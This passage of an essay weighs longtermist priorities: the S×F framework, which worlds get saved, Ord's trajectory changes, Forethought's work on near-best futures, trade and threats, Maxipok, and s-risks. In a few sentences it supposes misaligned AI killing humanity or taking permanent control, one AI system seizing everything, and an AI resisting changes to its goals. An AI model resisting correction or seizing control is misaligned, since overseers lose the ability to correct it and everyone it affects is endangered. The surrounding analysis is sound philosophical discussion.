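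Taken literally, the guesses imply much more than the paper claims. If scale favours flourishing by a factor of 100 and the other two factors cancel, a dollar spent on flourishing does about 100 times as much good as one spent on survival. Pairing the extreme guesses gives a range of 10 to 1,000 times. MacAskill and Trammell conclude only that flourishing is "at least in the same ballpark" as survival, and MacAskill says he isn't confident that it ranks higher. Their caution seems right, since multiplying three guesses multiplies their errors, but it means that their conclusion rests more on judgement than on the numbers. On their own figures for scale and neglect, work on survival would do more good per dollar only if work on flourishing were at least 1,000 to 10,000 times harder. Nobody has ever measured a change in F, so a gap that large is less implausible than it sounds.

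The formula also leaves out everything before 2100, including the deaths of everyone now alive. MacAskill notes that special obligations to the present generation generally favour work on survival. A donor who gives those obligations significant weight has a reason to fund the engineers whatever the estimate of F.

### Which world gets saved?

The calculations above treat a rescued world as an average one. Trammell questioned this assumption in *Which World Gets Saved* (2018), seven years before the S × F paper.

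We can check the earlier example by counting worlds. Suppose 50 are well run, with an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, and 50 are badly run, with an F of 1% and a 38% risk.

| | Well run | Badly run | Average F |
|---|---|---|---|
| All worlds | 50 | 50 | 10% |
| Worlds that survive unaided | 49 | 31 | 12% |
| Worlds that need saving | 1 | 19 | 1.9% |

Forethought compares the 1.9% with the 10% in the top row and concludes that raising S is worth about a fifth of what it seemed. But the 10% is an average taken before anyone knows which worlds survive, while F is by definition the value of the future given survival. On these numbers F is about 12%, because badly run worlds are less likely to survive. This correction slightly strengthens the argument, since a rescued world is then worth less than a sixth as much, on average, as one that would have survived anyway.

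If rescued worlds were as good as the other survivors, ending all catastrophe would gain 2.4% of the best feasible future. Because they are worse, it would gain only 0.38%. Perfecting the worlds that survive anyway would gain about 70%, so the ratio of this gain to the gain from ending catastrophe rises from 29 to 185.

No similar discount applies to work on F. In the worst case, the policy group's work helps only badly run worlds. Those worlds have a 62% chance of surviving, compared with 80% on average, so the work would lose less than a quarter of its value.

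How much this matters depends on how different the two kinds of world are, and MacAskill and Trammell chose an extreme contrast as an illustration. If well-run worlds had an F of 12% and badly run ones 8%, with the same risks as before, a rescued world would be worth 8.2% and an ordinary survivor about 10.5%, a discount of about a fifth. Nobody has evidence about which contrast is closer to the truth.

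The value of preventing a catastrophe also depends on its cause. In *Which World Gets Saved*, Trammell contrasts two hypotheses about human psychology. Either violence will keep declining until it disappears, or people will always be prone to bouts of rage and the wars and mass torture that come with them. An asteroid is equally likely to hit either kind of world, so deflecting it saves an average world, while preventing a nuclear war mostly saves the violent kind.

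In an extreme case, this could make the work harmful. Suppose a peaceful future is worth +10 and a violent one −10, and we think a peaceful one is 60% likely. The future is then worth +2 on average, so we should deflect the asteroid. But suppose also that the risk of a war that ends civilisation is 1% if people are peaceful and 20% if they are violent. Then a world that we save from such a war has a 93% chance of being violent, and its future is worth about −8.6. Trammell compares the risk of war in such a case to a fuse, which turns off the lights instead of letting the house burn. These numbers are invented, and they ignore the people whom the war would kill.

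Readers of the post found several weaknesses in this argument. An accidental war reveals little about how violent people are, and Trammell conceded that if much of the work against nuclear war prevents accidents, it may not differ much from deflecting asteroids. Behaviour also depends on circumstances, so one leader's decision to launch missiles is weak evidence of what people will be like in a thousand years, especially if institutions can change how they behave. Another reader often used this kind of reasoning to compare projects but wasn't sure it had ever led to a useful conclusion.

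*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that preventing extinction mainly moves probability to worlds only slightly better than extinct ones, not to worlds with astronomical value. As an illustration, it spreads the possible number of future lives evenly over the orders of magnitude from 1 to 10⁴⁰. The average is around 10³⁸, but half of the futures contain fewer than 10²⁰ lives. If the worlds saved from extinction come from this lower half, saving one is worth a minute fraction of what the average suggests. It seems plausible that a civilisation stumbling from one crisis to the next would fall in the lower half. This is much less plausible for a healthy civilisation that deflects an asteroid, since it would be otherwise unchanged.

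The donor should therefore ask what kind of pandemic the engineers' lamps would protect against. A natural pandemic could strike almost any world. An engineered one is more likely where governments build biological weapons or where many people want to use them, so preventing it would tend to save worse worlds. Work that makes people more cooperative tends to save better ones, as Trammell pointed out in reply to a reader, because it lowers the risk of war only where people do become more cooperative.

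### When one act changes both factors

Few real projects change only S or only F. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of any act into two parts by comparing it with a baseline in which one wastes the money. Let P be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid one, measured from the value of a catastrophe. The subscript x stands for the act and b for the baseline:

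Change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

They call the first term the act's existential impact, which is the gain from making catastrophe less likely without changing how good the future would be if no catastrophe happened. The second term is the trajectory impact, the gain from changing how good that future would be.

Their test case is a world government. Terrorists will soon have bioweapons that could kill everyone, with a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk completely, but it would also reduce moral and cultural diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If the future without the government is worth 1:

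- Existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01
- Trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05

The government lowers the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95. But Bostrom's Maxipok rule, which is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, favours setting up the government. A 5% loss is too small to be a "drastic" curtailment of humanity's potential, so it doesn't count as an existential catastrophe and has no weight under the rule.

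The result depends on the size of the risk. If terrorists had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the government would raise the expected value from 0.90 to 0.95. If the risk were 5%, the expected value would be the same with or without the government.

It also depends on the assumption that what we do now doesn't affect survival after this century, which is doubtful in this case. If terrorists keep their weapons and the risk stays at 1% in each century, the chance of surviving six centuries is only about 94%. The world government, at 95%, would then be the better choice. MacAskill and Assadi could answer that people would have six centuries to find a gentler defence, such as the engineers' lamps, whereas the loss of freedom would be permanent. That is a good answer if people are likely to find such a defence. Comparing one century of risk with a permanent loss of value can therefore mislead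 in either direction.

A defender of Maxipok can also deny that such cases come up. Bostrom said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad. MacAskill and Assadi use the name Dichotomy for an extreme form of this view, in which nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to some high value, and nothing we do can produce one in between. If Dichotomy were true, no government could make the future just 5% worse, and nearly all of an act's impact would be existential. MacAskill and Assadi reject Dichotomy, partly because different groups may divide space between them and use their shares very differently.

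They would replace Maxipok with the broader aim of avoiding bad lock-ins and improving any that happen. They suggest prioritizing "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. An existential risk of 0.1% would qualify. So would the legal status of digital minds, if getting it right made the future 0.1% better. This test seems more useful than asking whether a loss is drastic, although it requires estimates that nobody can yet make to within a factor of ten.

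### Ord's four ways to bend the curve

A better future can mean one that is better at every moment, or one that becomes good sooner. Toby Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* separates these possibilities by drawing the value of humanity at each moment as a curve, from now until the end of our history. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. (This requires that value adds up over time, which rules out views with a ceiling on the total.) He considers four simple ways to change the curve:

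- An advancement moves it earlier, so that we reach every later stage a year sooner, for example.
- A speed-up compresses it, so that we do in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010.
- A gain raises it by a fixed amount at all times. Saving a species or a work of art might do this.
- An enhancement raises it by a fixed percentage at all times. Improving humanity's values before they lock in might do this.

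Let v₀ be the value per year now, v_end the value per year at the end, v_avg the average, and T the length of the future in years. If something outside our control fixes the end date, such as the death of the sun, the changes are worth:

- Advancement by d years: (v_end − v₀) × d
- Speed-up by a factor g: (v_end − v_avg) × (1 − 1/g) × T
- Gain of a per year: a × T
- Enhancement by a factor h: (h − 1) × v_avg × T

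An advancement is worth surprisingly little. It replaces a year at today's level with a year at the final level and changes only the dates of everything in between, so the formula for its value does not include the length of the future.

For example, suppose that humanity lasts a million years and produces 1 unit of value a year now, 100 a year at the end, and 80 a year on average. In the other columns, the future is ten times as long, or its average and final levels are ten times as high.

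| Change | Basic case | Ten times as long | Ten times as good per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement by one year | 99 | 99 | 999 |
| Speed-up of 1% | 200,000 | 2 million | 2 million |
| Gain of 0.01 a year | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Enhancement of 1% | 800,000 | 8 million | 8 million |
| Chance of survival up from 80% to 81% | 1 million | 10 million | 10 million |

(One should multiply every figure by the 80% chance of surviving, which leaves the comparison unchanged.)

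Only the values of speed-ups, enhancements and survival grow with both the length and the quality of the future, so in a vast future these three are worth far more than the other two. The formulas for the value of survival and enhancement are almost the same. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, or 1.0125, and a 1.25% enhancement does the same. In terms of S and F, that enhancement raises F from 10% to 10.125%.

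Advancements and speed-ups become harmful if faster progress also brings the end sooner. This could happen if humanity is going to destroy itself with a technology that it will invent at a certain stage. Reaching every stage a year earlier would then shorten our history by a year, a loss of 1 unit in the basic case. A speed-up of 1% would lose about 790,000 units. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord argues that how little we know about what will end our history undermines the usual case for advancing progress. He suggests trying to advance some kinds of progress relative to others instead.

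Even if humanity's end date is fixed, speeding up general progress compares poorly with reducing existential risk. In a future of a million years, advancing progress by one year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve, since a year's advancement might take roughly a year of work by everyone alive.

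Like most trajectory changes, enhancements are difficult because they have to be permanent and must not be something that later people would have done anyway. Farming began independently in at least five places, so whoever started it first probably gave humanity an advancement, not a lasting increase in speed. Extinction avoids this problem because nobody can correct it later. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* treats this as a large part of why existential risk matters so much, and suggests that enhancements have the best chance of lasting if they are locked in.

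An improvement might also never happen by itself because the people in charge don't want it. If happiness is what really matters, but a society that values only the satisfaction of preferences comes to control the future, its members may never see anything to correct. An enhancement then depends on who holds power when the decisions are made, which is what the policy group works on. A donor should ask the group why its reforms would still be making a difference in a million years. It isn't enough for the reforms to be good, because good reforms are the ones that later people are most likely to make for themselves.

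### What if catastrophe is likely?

MacAskill's numbers reflect his view that we will probably survive, which many people who worry about advanced AI don't share. If S is 5% and F is 10%, preventing all catastrophe would gain 9.5% of the value of the best feasible future, while perfecting the future would gain only 4.5%. If S is 1%, the gains are 9.9% and 0.9%. Someone pessimistic about survival can still think that improving flourishing would gain more, but only if she thinks F is even lower than S.

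The selection effect also shrinks, because when nearly every world needs saving, we learn little about a world from the fact that it needs saving. Suppose well-run worlds have a 90% risk of catastrophe and badly run ones 99%, with F at 19% and 1% as before. A rescued world is now worth about 9.6% of the best, compared with 17% for one that survives unaided. The gap is a bit less than half of the unaided world's value, down from five sixths before.

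A high risk also makes work on F harder, since that work helps only in the worlds that survive. If S is 95%, those worlds mostly resemble the one we expect, and the policy group can plan for it. If S is 5%, something unusual probably saved them. Perhaps a war destroyed the computer industry, a small group seized power and halted AI research, or governments cooperated far better than anyone had predicted. A treaty on the rights of digital minds might matter a great deal if governments had cooperated, but not at all if war had destroyed the computer industry. Strengthening governments could be good if their wisdom had saved the world and bad if a coup had. The group would have to find a reform that works in all these worlds and lasts through the upheaval that saved them.

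Low odds of survival don't always have this effect. If survival depended on a single technical gamble with a 5% chance of success, the surviving worlds would be quite ordinary apart from their luck. The policy group could plan for them much as before, though its work would still have only a 5% chance of being useful.

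## Will a surviving civilisation reach a near-best future without help?

If a surviving civilisation will reach a near-best future without help, the policy group has little to offer. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) think a civilisation is unlikely to reach one unless people aim for it. They compare the task to sailing to an uninhabited island. An expedition is more likely to arrive if the island is big and close, if the crew steers for it, or if the ship can send out small boats and only some of them have to land. Likewise, we are more likely to reach a near-best future if many kinds of future qualify, if most people come to want the right one, or if the few who want it can bargain with everyone else.

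A near-best future is one that achieves more than half of the value of the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill, who call such futures "mostly-great" and use "near-best" only above 90%, measure value with gambles. A future is worth less than half of the best if a coin toss between the best and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain. So anyone who puts a wonderful-sounding future below one half has to prefer the coin toss, at least as something to hope for. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't intuitively obvious, and allow that it might be wrong to take such a gamble with everyone's lives.

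### How a wonderful world could fall short

Since the beginning of agriculture, most people have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished criminals with great cruelty, and even the victims often didn't realise that these things were wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill think today's societies also do serious wrong without realising it. The harm from factory farming alone may outweigh most or all of the gains in human welfare over the last few centuries. People with other values would name other catastrophes. If abortion is killing, it causes over a hundred times as many deaths as homicide. A cosmopolitan would point to the millions of children who die each year of easily preventable diseases. These people can't all be right, but if any of them is, most of the world doesn't treat an ongoing catastrophe as one.

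Perhaps wealth and technology will solve such problems. To test this, Moorhouse and MacAskill return to "common-sense utopia", the modest utopia from the earlier argument about a ceiling on goodness. Its hundred billion people are happy, free and at peace, and can choose among many cultures. Science advances without endangering anyone, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. An easygoing liberal might say there is little left to improve.

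A surviving civilisation could still miss out on most of the value it could have created. If every happy life adds value, a happy society that stays in one solar system has only a tiny fraction of the value of one that fills billions of galaxies. Its members wouldn't notice the loss, because making a society larger doesn't make its existing members better off.

They could also be wrong about what makes a life good. Today health, money and education help people on nearly any theory of wellbeing, so it rarely matters which theory is right. But a civilisation that can design minds could create beings who live in constant bliss without friends, knowledge or freedom. That would be excellent if only pleasure counts, but close to worthless if those other things matter. Filling galaxies with striving, cultured lives would be just as wasteful if only pleasure counts.

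Digital minds raise a similar problem. Their owners might keep them contented but far worse off than they could have been. Or digital minds might get full voting rights, multiply faster than humans and soon outvote them, which would be a disaster if human values are distinctively important. Often, no option guarantees a great future on every reasonable moral view.

Even a slight impatience could be very costly. Suppose people in 2100 discount each later year by 2%. They would accept one extra unit of value next year in exchange for losing half a unit in every year from 2300 onwards, because after discounting, all those losses add up to less than half a unit. Over a million years, the real loss is about 500,000 units. (MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, gives a similar example in which the losses begin in 2250, but on those numbers a discounter would narrowly refuse.)

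### When the factors multiply

To explain how one flaw can do so much damage, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of the future as a product of several factors. Suppose the donor cares about the size of the future civilisation, and about how happy, free, varied and fair to digital minds it is. It scores 70% on each. The average score is 70%, but the value of the future is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

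For the product to exceed one half, the civilisation's scores would have to average at least 87%. With ten factors, scores of 70% would give a product of only 3%. A single bad score lowers the product even more. MacAskill gives an example of five scores between 87% and 99% and a sixth of 3%. The six scores average 78%, but their product is about 2%.

In another version, a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The average future is then worth about 0.03, while one at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures are worth more than half that much.

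These results depend heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. If all five rose and fell together, perhaps because wise people tend to get everything right, the average future would be worth about 0.17, and roughly one in eight futures would be worth more than half of the maximum. If the factors were added instead of multiplied, the average would be 0.5.

Multiplication is plausible for some pairs of factors. If only conscious experience counts, a huge civilisation without it has no value. Multiplication is less plausible for others, since too little variety might remove a tenth of the value rather than nearly all of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare the future to a life that goes splendidly except for severe depression, which may be closer to an ordinary life than to the best ones. That is true of many lives, but a civilisation has far more ways than a person to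 make up for a weakness. One of the authors called this "certainly exploratory work" in a reply to a reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of the essay.

### Which theories make the target wide?

How many futures count as near-best depends on how value grows as a civilisation gets larger.

| View | What a near-best future requires | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Value has no ceiling and grows in proportion to resources | Nearly all reachable galaxies, put to nearly their best use | Narrow |
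| The value of the whole universe has a ceiling | The same, in practice | Narrow |
| What humanity adds has a ceiling, with good and bad things capped separately | Enough good, and almost nothing bad | Narrow |
| What humanity adds has a ceiling, which applies to the balance of good over bad | A modest surplus of good | Wide |

On the first view, even a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of what is possible. A ceiling on the value of the whole universe hardly changes this, because the universe probably contains vast numbers of other civilisations. Ours can therefore change the total only slightly, and a smooth value curve is almost straight over such a small range.

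A ceiling on what humanity itself adds could make the target much wider. Suppose *g* units of good are worth g/(1 + g), so that the ceiling is 1. Let one unit be what a common-sense utopia around a single star provides, which puts that utopia halfway to the ceiling. If we treat *b* units of bad in the same way, there are two ways to combine them:

Separate caps: V = g/(1 + g) − b/(1 + b)

One cap on the balance (when g is larger than b): V = (g − b)/(1 + g − b)

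If good and bad are capped separately, a future with ten units of good and one of bad scores 0.41, while a future with five units of good and none of bad scores 0.83. If a single cap applies to good minus bad, the first future scores higher, at 0.90 to 0.83.

The two methods differ even more in a large civilisation. If our descendants settle all 10²² stars within reach and turn one of them into a hell, the value of the whole is just under one half with separate caps, but still almost perfect with one cap. So a near-best future is easy to reach only on the last view in the table.

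On that view, if a million galaxies of misery are exactly balanced by galaxies of happiness, the total value is zero. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star raises it to one half, which is odd because hardly anything has changed. If there is also no limit to how bad a future can be, as seemed likely earlier, a small chance of a terrible future can make extinction look better than survival.

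Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that few plausible views are easygoing. But we can't learn how likely each kind of theory is by counting kinds, and the rarest kind in the table may be the closest to what many people believe. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider only views on which every pair of gambles can be ranked. Someone who thinks two very different utopias are incomparable can't say what percentage of the best future's value either achieves.

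A donor who can't choose between theories might average the values they give. Suppose she finds three views equally likely, and the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on one that puts no ceiling on value and 0.8 on each of two that do. The average is 0.53, so the utopia just counts as near-best. But this method gives the best feasible future a value of 1 on every view, however large the universe is. So when astronomers in the 1920s began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, anyone using this method should have given the view without a ceiling less than a billionth of its former weight in everyday choices. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that absurd and prefer methods that give this view more influence, which again makes a near-best future look like a narrow target.

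### Will people find the good and act on it?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether our descendants might reach a narrow moral target by aiming for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. For our descendants to succeed in the same way, most of those with power would have to discover what is good, want to promote it, and be able to do so.

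Advanced AI makes the first step easier to imagine. AI systems could reason about ethics better than any philosopher and settle many factual disputes that now look like moral ones. They could also simulate each person's reflection billions of times, for the equivalent of millions of years. Forethought found that a surprising number of the essay's draft readers thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of ending up with the right values.

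People's present agreement on moral questions is weak evidence that their views would eventually converge. Two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Past moral progress isn't much better as evidence. We naturally approve of the values our own history gave us, and industrial economies may have favoured those values for reasons that will disappear when human labour is no longer needed. Many of the groups whose treatment improved also campaigned for themselves. Chickens can't do that, and people might design digital minds never to do it.

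Careful reflection might lead people to the same values if there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. But those facts might be so strange that people would not want to act on them. People might also prefer not to learn them if believing them would change what they want.

If there are no such facts, people have less reason to resist their own conclusions but also less reason to agree. To want the same future, even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences is best and which physical structures produce it most efficiently. Forethought thinks that shared human preferences are far too weak to produce this agreement. That is a serious problem only if small disagreements lead to a large loss of value. If many kinds of bliss are nearly as good as the best kind, each utilitarian could be quite satisfied with how the other used their galaxies.

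This argument also affects how much it matters whether humans stay in charge. Many people expect humans to agree with one another after reflection, but not with AIs or aliens. Forethought doubts this, because anything strong enough to lead all humans to the same narrow target would probably lead other minds there too. In the 2026 *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse contrasts a "humanity forever" view with the view that a great future must be radically different from humanity today. People who agree about preventing an AI catastrophe could disagree deeply about what should happen next.

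The second step is wanting to promote the good. The best reason to expect this is that rich people run out of things to buy for themselves. Suppose someone spends *x* dollars on herself and *y* on doing good, and her satisfaction is

U = ln(x) + y/1,000,000

Someone with only a faint wish to do good might spend her first million dollars on herself, but get more satisfaction from spending any further money on doing good. If she had a billion dollars, she would give away 99.9% of it. Our descendants may be millions or billions of times richer than we are, so even if they wish only faintly to do good, they could end up using most of their wealth for it.

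Selfish wishes may have no limit. Someone might want to collect galaxies, or value twice as many years of bliss twice as highly. Unselfish wishes can also go wrong, for instance if people fill space with temples to a false god. Forethought estimates that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth without spending the principal, and that they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is only weak evidence, because billionaires are still far poorer than our descendants might be, but it doesn't suggest that greater wealth alone will lead people to spend mostly on others.

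Even people who know what is good and want it might be unable to bring it about. Competition could shape the future more than anyone's choices do, or an early lock-in could rule out the best outcomes before people recognise them. Forethought thinks it unlikely that most people will know what is good, want it and manage to bring it about.

### What trade could rescue

A civilisation might reach a near-best future even if most people don't want one. Suppose half of all power belongs to people who would be content with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, and the other half to people who want as many happy lives as possible. If they divide the 20 billion reachable galaxies equally, the second group gets half of what it wants, while the first has billions of galaxies it doesn't need. If the first group trades those galaxies for resources nearer home, both get almost everything they want. A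 much smaller second group could make the same deal, provided it had something to offer.

Groups can also gain when the different things they value can exist in the same place. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom could agree to create beings who have both. If a mixed society achieves 80% of what is possible on each view, both groups do better than if each took half of the resources. If it achieves only 40%, both would do better by dividing the resources equally.

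Trade is easier when the groups care about quite different things. A person who wants to worship one god can probably make a better deal with an environmentalist than with someone who wants to worship another god. Trade is hardest when several groups each want as many galaxies as possible for one very particular purpose, because a mixture would probably serve all of them badly.

In that case, the outcome depends on how much the people with the right values own at the start. Forethought guesses that altruists will be about ten times as common among people who always want more resources as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 is altruistic, altruists will make up about 1% of that group. Even if all the altruists had the right values, a future that divided the galaxies in those proportions would achieve only about 1% of its potential, plus whatever the other groups did well by accident.

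Trade therefore works best for moral views that are easy to satisfy. Their followers might need only a small fraction of all resources to get nearly everything they want, so Forethought recommends ensuring that they get that fraction. This seems a good policy even to someone who rejects those views, because it uses so few resources.

Forethought thinks that if nobody aimed for a near-best future, self-interest could still produce one far better than the present but far below the best. Adam Smith's butcher and baker provide our dinner out of self-interest, and selfish people with advanced technology would make their own lives much better. But they would have little reason to create happy strangers, and they might create miserable servants.

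### How threats and concentrated power could destroy it

People who can bargain can also make threats. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't care about them. She can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he hands over some of his resources. He can refuse, in which case animals suffer, or give in and have less to spend on what he values. Either way, he would probably be better off if Alice didn't exist.

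Even rare threats could ruin an otherwise excellent future. Suppose people devote 99% of all resources to the best possible use and the remaining 1% to carrying out threats. If a unit of resources does 50 times as much harm when used for threats as it does good elsewhere, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49 of the best possible one. If it does 100 times as much, the future is slightly worse than extinction. On views that cap good and bad things separately, much less harm would be enough to ruin the future.

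Forethought says it hasn't looked into the problem of threats in depth. Little about it is public, partly because writing about threats can make them more likely. Forethought doesn't assume that laws would prevent threats, since it is unclear whether every group would agree to such laws or whether the laws would last.

Concentrated power also does harm by making it more likely that no powerful person holds the right values, in which case nobody can trade on behalf of those values. If one person in a thousand has the right values, a randomly chosen group of ten has about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a group of 5,000 has a more than 99% chance. The small group's real odds are probably worse, because people who seize power are not a random sample.

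Spreading power widely isn't enough by itself to produce a near-best future. A majority might ban something it doesn't care for, even if a minority considers it the most valuable thing in the universe. The timing of a bargain matters too. People who are still fairly poor might sell their claims to distant galaxies cheaply in exchange for comfort, but some of them will want the galaxies for themselves once they are comfortable.

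In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put F below 1%. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of the possibility of convergence and trade, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after closer study.

### The case for Maxipok

Someone who works on AI alignment could accept most of this and still think that survival matters far more. If AI systems much more intelligent than we are arrive soon and are misaligned, they will kill us or take control permanently. If they are aligned, they can advise us, correct our moral mistakes, expose plots to seize power and enforce bargains. Very few people are cruel enough to want a miserable universe, and anyone who owned billions of galaxies could give nearly all of them away without missing them.

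Some critics of the series hold roughly this view, and think that solving alignment would secure most of the future's value. If they are right, the factors that Moorhouse and MacAskill multiply would be correlated, because all of them would depend on whether alignment succeeds. Futures would cluster into the nearly worthless and the excellent, as Dichotomy claims, and Bostrom's Maxipok rule would be sound. The rule would also keep people focused on dangers they can identify, since nobody knows which subtle moral error our descendants are likely to make.

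Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* examines three reasons to believe Dichotomy. The first comes from Bostrom, who suggested in a 2013 reply to Beckstead that many sufficiently good civilisations "would over time asymptote to the optimal track". Gravity has a similar effect on objects passing a planet, which fall in if they come close enough and otherwise escape. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of what is possible might likewise go on to achieve 90%.

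This supports Maxipok only if it is true of nearly every civilisation that gets past the 1% mark. The dictator who doesn't care what is right is a counterexample, as are people who suspect that moral arguments would change their minds and so make commitments they can't undo.

Alignment doesn't remove the problem, because it leaves open whose values the AI will follow. An AI that does what its owner wants will pursue a mediocre goal if the owner has one. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, and people may treat AI advisers the same way. One could define alignment more strictly, so that it succeeds only if AI systems lead us to the right values. Solving alignment would then bring most of the value, but the task would include much of what MacAskill wants done to improve F.

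### Do ceilings or extremes create two clusters?

A ceiling on value could also produce two clusters. If the ceiling is fairly low, most surviving civilisations might get close to it, and extinction would matter much more than anything else that could happen to us. But the ceiling can't be so low that today's world is already near it, because then extinction would destroy little of the future's potential. And if badness has no floor, terrible futures can differ enormously in how bad they are, so making them less terrible would be important even if it didn't prevent an existential catastrophe.

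The third reason is that the best use of resources may be vastly better than almost any other, in which case a future that filled space with anything else would be nearly worthless by comparison. In Forethought's precise version of this claim, the best uses are those at least 90% as good as the very best one. The claim holds only if the other likely uses, excluding harmful ones, are on average less than a thousandth as good as these.

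How close a surviving civilisation comes to a near-best future depends on how good the likely uses of matter are. The fact that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless is a bad reason to expect it to fall short. Almost all arrangements are also useless as cars, yet General Motors still produces cars.

The evidence about human experience is mixed. When researchers asked people to compare their two most intense experiences, over half said the most intense was at least twice as intense as the next, and many gave much higher ratios. But our sense of brightness, loudness and weight rises roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. Both could be true, since holding newborn twins is probably less than twice as good as holding one baby, though either may be many times better than eating ice cream.

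Forethought also offers a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best possible experience, followed by a neutral life for the rest of the ten years. Three days is a little less than a thousandth of ten years. Most people would probably hesitate to choose the three days, which suggests that they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than their own best moments. But they may be unable to imagine such an experience, and we did not evolve to feel as good as possible. Forethought remains agnostic, which seems right.

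Agnosticism on this point also weakens the case for a very low F. The target is narrow if most uses of resources are less than half as good as the best. But if typical uses were a third as good as the best, a civilisation that used every galaxy in a typical way would miss the target and still achieve 33% of the best possible value. MacAskill's estimate of 5% to 10% requires typical uses to be worse than that, or much of the universe to go unused.

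### Divided galaxies and divided opinions

Forethought's better reply to the two-cluster claim is that different groups may divide space between them. Suppose the best use of a galaxy is thousands of times better than any other. If people who want that use control 30% of the galaxies, the future is worth about 0.3, and at 31% it is worth about 0.31. Futures could then fall anywhere between the two clusters, and a donor could improve the future by slightly increasing the share that goes to people with good values.

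The strength of this reply depends on whether several groups divide the galaxies between them. If one government, company or AI system takes control of everything, the future might still be close to all or nothing in value. Forethought expects star systems to be easier to defend than to attack, which would help several groups keep what they have, but one group could gain control of Earth before anyone leaves it.

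Forethought's second reply is that we are uncertain about nearly all of this. Averaging a forecast with two clusters and a forecast with a smooth spread gives some probability to futures in between. A defender of Maxipok could answer that if the best futures are far better when there are two clusters, those cases should dominate the average. Forethought objects that this reasoning has no stopping point. A theory on which the best uses are a thousand times better than the rest would be outweighed by one on which they are a hundred thousand times better, and that theory by one on which they are ten billion times better.

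The main lesson of the second reply for the donor is that she can stop following Maxipok without rejecting Dichotomy. Suppose she is 80% confident that there are two clusters, in which case the policy group's work would achieve nothing. She should still fund the group if, in the other 20% of cases, its work would do more than five times as much good as the engineers'. Maxipok is a good rule only for someone who is nearly certain of Dichotomy or doubts that the policy group could achieve much either way.

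### Steering for the island or improving the ship

A reader in the 2026 discussion accepts that the target is narrow but doubts that anyone should aim for it, since by Forethought's own account we will probably never reach the island. The reader would rather think of society as a ship drifting through better and worse waters, and would improve the ship so that it reliably moves towards better ones. Even if it never reached the best waters, it might settle somewhere very good.

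Moorhouse largely agrees. He thinks the strategy most likely to produce a great future could plausibly be a bad one in some cases, for example if it meant giving all power to a few people and hoping that they choose well. He defends "make great futures more likely" only as a rule of thumb for raising the expected value of the future. Maxipok, too, can be defended only as a rule of thumb, and both rules can overlook improvements that don't cross a threshold. On Forethought's scale, raising a future from 10% to 20% of the best is worth as much as raising it from 45% to 55%, but only the second change makes it near-best.

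Moorhouse hopes that the two approaches will usually recommend the same work, such as preventing a small group from seizing power. The reader answers with a point from the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* that the nearest improvement sometimes leads away from the best outcome. A permanent treaty that gives digital minds modest protections might be an example. Suppose the treaty guarantees a future worth 0.2, and without it we get a future worth either 0.9 or 0.1. The donor should support the treaty if she thinks the chance of the 0.9 future is below one in eight, and oppose it if she thinks the chance is higher.

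## How could suffering on a vast scale arise, and what is done to prevent it?

The policy group hopes to make good futures better. The research institute works on the worst futures, the ones s-risks could lead to. DiGiovanni sums up the usual case for putting s-risks first in three premises:

1. We should focus on the long-term future, because most of the beings we can affect will live then and we can predictably make things better for them.
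2. Reducing intense suffering should be among our top priorities for that future.
3. The most effective way to do this is to avoid the worst plausible outcomes.

The second premise depends mostly on how much weight suffering deserves. Someone who accepts it could still reject the first, since nobody has a good record of predicting events thousands of years ahead. DiGiovanni answers that if something we do this century affects whether the world locks in conditions that lead to vast suffering, we mostly need to predict this century. The rise of a very powerful AI could cause such a lock-in. An AI judges any plan to change its goals by the goals it has now, so it has a reason to keep them. But it may be hard to tell in advance which conditions are dangerous.

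The third premise makes two claims about how suffering is distributed. One is that much of the suffering we should expect comes from a few causes that people today can influence. Mental illness, by contrast, may have no single root cause, so anyone trying to reduce it may have to choose among many treatments. Factory farming shows how much one development can matter. The number of land animals killed for meat rose from about 10 billion a year in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020, and DiGiovanni thinks this plausibly accounts for a large share of all the suffering in Earth's history.

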